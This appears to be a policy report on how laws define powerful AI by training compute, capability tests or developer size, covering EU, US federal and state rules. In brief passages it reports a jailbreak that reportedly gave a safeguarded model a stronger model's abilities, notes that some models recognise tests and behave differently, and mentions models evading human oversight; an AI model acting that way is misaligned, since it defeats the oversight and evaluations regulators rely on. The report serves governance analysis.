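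Adding inference compute to a threshold would be difficult because, unlike training compute, it differs from one user and one question to the next. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, points out that such a threshold would depend on how people use the model. A developer could not work out before release whether the model qualified. Ord suggests a two-part test instead. A law could cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to use large amounts of inference. He concedes that this test would lose some of the clarity that makes compute attractive as a threshold.

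A stronger version of the objection was common in early 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that the largest pre-training runs had disappointed their developers and argued that laws based on scale could lose their effect just as new methods raised the risks. Even then, others disputed that pre-training had reached its limits. But thresholds have a problem whether or not the largest models keep growing, because using more compute at inference can make a smaller model more capable.

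Ord doesn't think regulators need to abandon compute thresholds. Extra inference also improves models that took a great deal of compute to train, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. This argument is good for a law meant to identify the most capable models of the moment, but weak for one meant to address a fixed danger, because a model trained with less compute can, with enough inference, reach the level that worried the legislature a year or two earlier.

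### Operations that count for too much, too little or nothing

A compute threshold gives equal weight to every operation it counts. A post by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. The extra reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

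Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute and improve a model only slightly. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. According to Ord, the reinforcement learning took about 10^26 operations, yet performance does not seem to have improved much. A regulator cannot correct for this by multiplying reinforcement learning compute by a fixed number, because the right number differs so much between models.

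Other compute is never counted, or is counted only under some laws. The clearest case is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student's ability depends on the compute used to train it, to train the teacher, and to generate the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI says that current policies typically count only the first. The uncounted share can be large. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

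It isn't obvious how a law should count the teacher's compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses it to produce ten small models. If the law added the teacher's full compute to each student, all ten would be above the EU's threshold, including one designed to correct spelling on a phone. If the law divided the teacher's compute by the number of students, each would get 5 × 10^24, and the company could lower that figure by making more students. The European Commission's guidelines leave the teacher's compute out, which keeps the calculation simple but makes a capable student look like an ordinary small model.

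Similar questions arise when developers train on text that another model wrote, or reuse parts of an older model. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU Act counts compute used this way, but the Biden order did not. Developers now also use models to filter and grade data, and to build practice environments with tasks and scoring rules, and it is hard to say how much of that work belongs to any one model.

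According to Epoch AI, regulators could keep up by changing the threshold from time to time if pre-training only became more efficient, but this does not help when developers move their compute into activities that the count leaves out. Regulators then have to change the definition of training compute as well, and nobody yet has good data on how much each activity adds to a model's ability. Even a perfect count would leave out the tools that a company connects to a model after training, such as web search or a programming environment, which can improve the model's results considerably.

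### Figures that outsiders cannot see

Developers of the closed models of 2026 have generally not published their training compute, so journalists, academics and rival companies cannot confirm which of these models exceed a legal threshold. They can estimate the compute, but only with a good deal of guesswork. Even Epoch AI, which does this work full time, calls its compute figures for o3 speculative.

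*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US under the Biden order and the UK all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and that none set up an independent technical means of checking that the figures were accurate or that companies had declared every relevant run. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but researchers have not systematically tested it against users who disguise their activity.

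Secrecy is a weaker objection to compute thresholds than it first appears, because a regulator can obtain logs and chip-rental records that the public cannot, and other tests of powerful AI would also depend on private information. Secrecy does more damage to public accountability, because if a company never notifies the regulator and the regulator never asks, outsiders have little evidence to show that either was wrong.

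### More models every year

As costs fall and budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with the 90% range in brackets.

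| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning were writing, about 30 publicly available models were above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. The median forecast is that 32 more models will cross the EU's threshold in 2026 and 48 more in 2028, so a regulator's workload would grow faster each year.

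These numbers are rough. Kumar and Manning report that their ranges contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the forecast to data from the same period, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on new data would be. Their database includes only notable models and probably misses some, but some models above the threshold will never reach the EU market, and others may not count as general-purpose. The forecast is therefore better evidence of the trend than of how many companies will have to file a notification.

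One response is to raise the threshold. Ansari's hardware paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU figure tenfold, to 10^26, and review it periodically. On the median forecast, that would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. By the end of 2028, however, the new threshold would cover 81 models, so the change would delay the growth in coverage by about two years.

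Another response is to tie the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, with the regulator updating the threshold every three months. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If someone then completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 at the next update. As the last column of the table shows, this rule would cover about 15 new models a year, and that number would hardly change.

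If a threshold is set relative to the largest training run, a developer who begins a six-month run cannot know where the threshold will be at the end, because a competitor may finish a larger run in the meantime. The regulator also needs to know the size of the largest run, which the company that ran it may be keeping secret. And the threshold rises as the largest run grows, even though better efficiency reduces the compute needed for a given ability. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year while efficiency improves threefold, the threshold quadruples and a given ability takes a third of the compute. A developer could then reproduce a model that had been exactly at the old threshold with a twelfth of the compute needed to reach the new one.

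Hooker proposes a different moving threshold, which would adjust to cover a fixed percentile of the models released each year. It would respond to changes across the whole field, not just to one very large run. But a rule covering the top 5% would cover twice as many models if developers released twice as many, so it would not keep the workload steady as Kumar and Manning's version does.

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on what the legislature is worried about. If it wants to watch the frontier, where new and poorly understood abilities appear first, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. To cover every model that can help with a particular kind of attack, the threshold should instead fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability. A threshold fixed at 10^25 or 10^26 soon stops serving either purpose.

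### Poor proxy or useful filter?

Hooker's broadest objection is to compute itself as a measure of risk. She points out that some small models easily outperform much larger ones. The language model Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best small models overtook more and more of the large ones between 2022 and 2024. She adds that researchers have been bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold rather than a somewhat higher or lower one. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data from training sets, occur in models far below both thresholds.

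The leaderboard evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters, not compute. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23. The smaller model used more compute, so its better results would be consistent with compute as a measure. Hooker's other points are stronger. The lack of a stated reason for the threshold figures is a serious weakness, and it matters especially to a company that has to reorganise its work because a model is slightly above one of them.

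Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short guide for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, warns that compute thresholds may lead developers to work on staying under the threshold instead of reducing danger, lead regulators to focus on models that are no riskier than others, and leave safety staff less time for present harms. Cohere develops language models itself and Hooker led its research arm, so the company had an interest in how models are regulated, though its warnings may still be right.

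Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose, since they defend it only as a first filter before testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that, although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if crossing a threshold only means registering a model with the government, the worst result of a badly placed threshold is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. It also argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

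This defence deals with over-inclusion as long as the duties are light, because testing can clear a harmless model. It is weaker for the EU's threshold, which triggers duties well beyond notification. Those duties would be a considerable burden if they applied to 165 models.

The defence does not deal with under-inclusion, because a second stage of testing can correct the first only for models that reach it. A model may stay below the threshold if its developer uses a more efficient method, relies on heavy inference or distils a capable student from a larger teacher, and the rule then gives nobody a reason to test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the general problem that thresholds emphasise what regulators can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could be dangerous and say that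 other rules partly cover them, but how well that works depends on those rules. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, for instance, probably wouldn't apply to Evo 2, the DNA model, however useful it became for designing a pathogen.

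## Can a law define powerful AI by what a model can do?

A law can define powerful AI by what a model can do, rather than by the number of operations used to train it. A capability threshold covers a model if tests or experts show that it can, for example, break into a well-defended network or guide an amateur through making a poison. It can cover a small model that a compute threshold misses, and leave out a large one that turns out to be harmless. However, it is difficult to measure ability accurately enough, and early enough, for a company's legal duties to depend on the result.

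### Three kinds of capability test

A legislature can set an absolute capability threshold in a dangerous field. For example, the law might cover any model that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack on it without human help. Of all the capability tests, this kind is the most closely tied to the harm the law aims to prevent. A model that meets the threshold also stays covered when better models are released. But the law needs a separate test for each danger, and it doesn't cover dangers it fails to list.

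A law can also use scores on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it could cover every model that averages above 80% on ten named tests of science, mathematics and programming. These tests are fairly cheap to run, and nobody has to predict which danger will appear. However, a general score is only a proxy for danger, as compute is. A specialised model could score poorly on these tests and still help someone design a virus.

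A law could also compare a model with its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous abilities.

Suppose the best model in wide use in October 2025 scored 50 on an index. A model released in October 2026 that scores 55 is a frontier model under the Forum's rule, even if a competitor released the same week scores 70. A year later, the 55-point model no longer qualifies because the 70-point model has been in use for 12 months.

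This rule has no figure to update, but its coverage depends on the pace of progress. In a fast year, many models beat last year's best, including some cheap ones. If progress stalls, the rule may cover no models, even though those in use are as dangerous as before. A model leaves the category because a competitor improved, even if it is no safer. Like a compute threshold tied to the largest training run, the rule therefore suits a law for monitoring the frontier better than one aimed at a particular weapon. The rule also doesn't specify what happens when a new model is better at programming but worse at biology, which is a bigger problem for an inspector than for an industry body.

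### The EU's test

The EU AI Act formally uses a relative test. Its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act doesn't specify how close a model has to come, or how recent the models in the comparison should be.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. The model may have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article names no benchmark or pass mark, so in practice the compute presumption at 10^25 operations serves as the test.

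The European Commission had the same problem defining the broader category of general-purpose models. It chose compute and type of output as its criteria because listing the capabilities that would qualify a model was not feasible. It may consider benchmarks later.

A developer above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue with its notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the classification stands.

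An ageing model is probably the best candidate for a rebuttal. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the compute threshold, but by the end of 2026 it was far behind the leading models, and the European Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced ones. Meta could submit benchmark results showing the gap. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission won't accept this argument from every developer whose model has fallen behind. If it did, the fixed threshold would in effect move with the leading models.

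For a model below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can designate a model on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of the threshold compute, is the kind of model for which this power exists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the part of the Act that sets out the criteria. The Commission must take into account:

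- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
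- its reach in the EU market, including the number of users.

The annex attaches no weights to these criteria. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment" and says thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of capability and risk. This flexibility lets the Commission designate a capable student model that learned from a much larger teacher, even if the student counts as small by compute, but it also makes the outcome hard to predict. The list mentions biological sequences, but the Commission probably can't use it to designate Evo 2, the DNA model, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

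A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of the end of 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the compute threshold or accepting a developer's rebuttal for a model above it. Developers therefore don't know how much evidence the Commission would want in either case.

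### Executive Order 14409

The United States has adopted a test that depends on capability alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order contains no compute figure. It directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

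The order also creates a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release.

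An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In the same article, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that only access is voluntary, because a developer cannot refuse the label, which depends on a benchmark it can neither see nor contest.

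The agencies finished the framework by the start of August. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the White House told large developers it would leave open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the testing programme. The news site Semafor cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones.

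If both reports are right, capability is only one of several conditions for review. An open-weight model could match a covered model at hacking and still avoid review, even though its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even confirm that a company took part, so outsiders cannot tell how many models, if any, the NSA has designated.

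In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown, and there was no sign of publication by early December. The White House has meanwhile promoted a separate voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed at the end of September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, and a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means around the start of February 2027. The companies also have their own deadlines of the end of December for an external auditor and the end of January for minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord applies to the companies that signed it,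 so it doesn't settle which models count as frontier models.

### Should the government keep the threshold secret?

A government has good reasons to classify a hacking benchmark. The tasks may reveal flaws that attackers could use, and a developer who knew them could train a model to score well or badly on them. Semafor adds that the review gives the government a head start on new cyberattack and defence capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

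These arguments support hiding the test questions, but they give much less support for hiding the threshold, the procedure and the outcomes. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that US export controls have for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The equivalent for AI would be a public list of the capabilities that trigger a review. A developer could then predict, before a training run ends, whether its model would face one.

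De Mooy also wants a written explanation of each decision, a right of appeal, and a rule that the developer may release the model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided. None of these measures would require the government to disclose test questions.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Large companies that have seen the rules can plan around them, while smaller ones have to guess. This matters less if the programme does exclude open-weight models, but developers can't confirm that without seeing the framework.

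The secret benchmark may track cyber risk better than a compute threshold does, but nobody outside the government and a few companies can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

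The US government has also acted outside the framework to restrict models because of their capabilities. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, it issued an export-control directive against two Anthropic models: Claude Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced model, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

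Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that Amazon had found the jailbreak, and that the government believed it gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. On 26 June the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

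The dispute shows why the type of capability test matters. The abilities of competing models such as GPT-5.5 were highly relevant if the test was whether Fable added to the existing danger, but made no difference if the test was whether Fable had passed a fixed level of hacking ability. The government had published no threshold, so Anthropic could not know which test applied. According to Anthropic, the directive also gave no specific details of the security concern.

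Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. The company had a commercial interest in making that argument. OpenAI made a similar complaint after it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he didn't like the government "picking the customers". The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description is fair if companies feel unable to refuse officially voluntary requests.

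### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The most detailed public capability thresholds come from AI companies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cyber risk. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

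In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and in *Path to Astra*, published in September, it named Astra its first model at that level. It released the model days later but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so reaching the highest threshold led to restricted access rather than a ban.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers helping attackers with more expertise and money to develop novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, in June 2026. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers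 significant help, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Such decisions depend on how much help counts as "significant" and how much damage an attack could do, and the company is making them about its own product.

California and New York rely on company thresholds like these. Both states require large developers above the compute line to publish a safety framework. Under California's SB 53, the framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds when a model reaches one. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

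SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This gives developers a reference point, but the law doesn't specify how capable a model must be to pose such a risk.

Supporters of this arrangement can point out that developers know their models best and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can amend an act. But two companies with equally dangerous models can have different duties. A cautious company that sets a low threshold takes on more work, and more risk of a fine, than a competitor that sets a high one. The law requires a company to follow its published threshold, but the company can later raise it, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

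### Can testers agree on a result?

A legal threshold based on capability needs a measurement that two competent testers would agree on. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard that is to get. The benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. A law with a threshold of 80% would therefore have covered Astra only if the tester used the second harness.

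The choice of harness should depend on the law's purpose. A test that compares models with each other needs a fair comparison, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure. A test for danger should probably use the strongest harness available, because a determined attacker would. Even then, somebody may build a better harness after the model's release, so a model could be below the threshold in June and above it in December without any further training.

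Benchmarks can also go out of date within months. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was about 0.5%. Less than six months later, a model had passed 50%, a score that a legislature might have chosen as a distant threshold. Once several models score close to 100%, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer show which is best, so it is useless for a relative definition. Saturation matters less for an absolute threshold, as long as passing it still demonstrates the ability the law is about.

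Some models can also recognise that they are in a test, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

Capability tests also come too late for some duties. By the time tests show that a finished model can attack a power grid, thieves may have had months to steal it, and the developer's staff may already be using it. Developers can shorten the delay by testing partly trained versions, or by forecasting from smaller models, although particular skills can appear suddenly. The EU rules partly allow for the delay by requiring early notification, and the US order does so by letting developers ask about models still in development.

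### Safety margins and government testing

Regulators can allow for measurement error by setting the threshold below the capability level that concerns them. Suppose a test has 100 independent hacking tasks, and the law is meant to cover models that succeed at least half the time. A model with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 40 and 60. If the threshold is 50, the law will miss that model almost half the time. If the threshold is 40, the law will miss it only about 2% of the time, but will also cover about half of the models whose true success rate is 40%.

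A ten-point margin allows for chance variation, but it would not have covered the 37-point gap between Astra's two results. To handle errors that large, a regulator needs to specify the harness or put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A law could likewise apply its precautions until tests convincingly show that a model is below the threshold. This protects the public better when tests are poor, but it gives developers of harmless models more to prove.

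Government testing can help with the problem of companies assessing themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that the company and the government will agree. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release. The US government still suspended access soon afterwards.

The federal testing centre in the US Commerce Department is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could politicise the findings. The centre has stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's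 *CAISI Letter* (2026) had already raised reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors under the executive order. They already have secure buildings and cybersecurity experts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and cost, though the federation considers both manageable. The centres would be less independent of the NSA, whose benchmark they would be checking, than of the developers, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

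## Should the size of the developer decide who is covered?

Compute and capability thresholds apply to individual models. A legislature can also use an entity-based threshold, which covers companies based on features such as revenue or research spending. California, New York and Illinois already combine a revenue threshold with a compute threshold, and Anthropic has proposed a similar combination for federal law. A developer knows last year's revenue and this year's research budget before it starts training a model, so it can tell early whether a law applies. But a company's size is an even less direct measure of danger than compute.

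### Risks outside any single model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules about models miss dangers that arise elsewhere in a company. If a developer discovers a much more efficient training method and guards it badly, a foreign government could steal it and build its own powerful models without accessing the developer's. An employee could also sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check.

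Other risks come from how a company uses its models internally. A developer might trade on financial markets with a model it never sells access to. The danger would then depend partly on the trading strategy and the other software involved. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. One might be a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, and the other a much weaker model trained on dangerous unpublished data. Regulators who assess each model separately could overlook what the two can do together.

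Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banking. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan place AI closer to banking, because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring and new attacks on it keep appearing.

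Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and reconnect their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or running.

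These arguments support duties that cover a company's conduct, but they don't show that size is the best way to choose which companies those duties apply to. A law could select developers by compute and then regulate their security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this could be a sensible intermediate step, though they prefer a threshold based on spending. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

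Supporters of a developer-size threshold expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models and are easier for legislators to follow. A high threshold also leaves out start-ups. And it avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, as a capability threshold does if the law applies only once they find one.

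But a spending threshold has its own counting problems. The sample clause counts only spending on models that learn from broad data and are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that also develops self-driving cars would have to divide its salaries and chip costs between the two kinds of research. Private companies rarely publish accounts that let outsiders check the division.

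### The $500 million line

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

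According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amended law instead uses the same revenue threshold as California. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that California legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections.

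The amending text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the main duties as follows.

| Duty of a developer with a model above 10^26 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
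| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with a new model | No | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and help pay for the state's oversight | No | Yes |

New York's civil penalty clause applies only to large developers, which can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the clause provides no fine.

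A large developer has to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. New York therefore regulates some of the company conduct that concerns Ball and Ramakrishnan, but only for developers that have crossed a compute threshold.

Illinois adopted its frontier AI law in July 2026. Several of the more onerous duties apply only to large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law requires a yearly independent audit from January 2028, which the California and New York laws do not.

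The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so it can lag behind a company's growth. A developer that earns $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not become "large" until January 2028, even if it releases one of the world's most capable models before then.

A company might also try to split into several firms, each below the threshold. The affiliate rule is meant to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that a split would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading developers.

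### Anthropic's proposal

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

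The compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal is a tenth of the one in the state laws, but its revenue test is narrower because it counts only revenue from AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rule would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) reported that Anthropic's earlier proposal, from July 2025, set the revenue threshold at only $100 million.

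News emerged in October 2026 that Anthropic had shown a draft bill to some members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts uses the framework's revenue and spending figures to explain the plan's scope in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

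David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected to the bill's compute threshold in a post on 17 October. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

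Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. But under the June framework, a developer that crosses it has duties only if it also meets the size conditions. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research would have none. Sacks's warning would come true only if the bill dropped the size conditions or many more companies met them.

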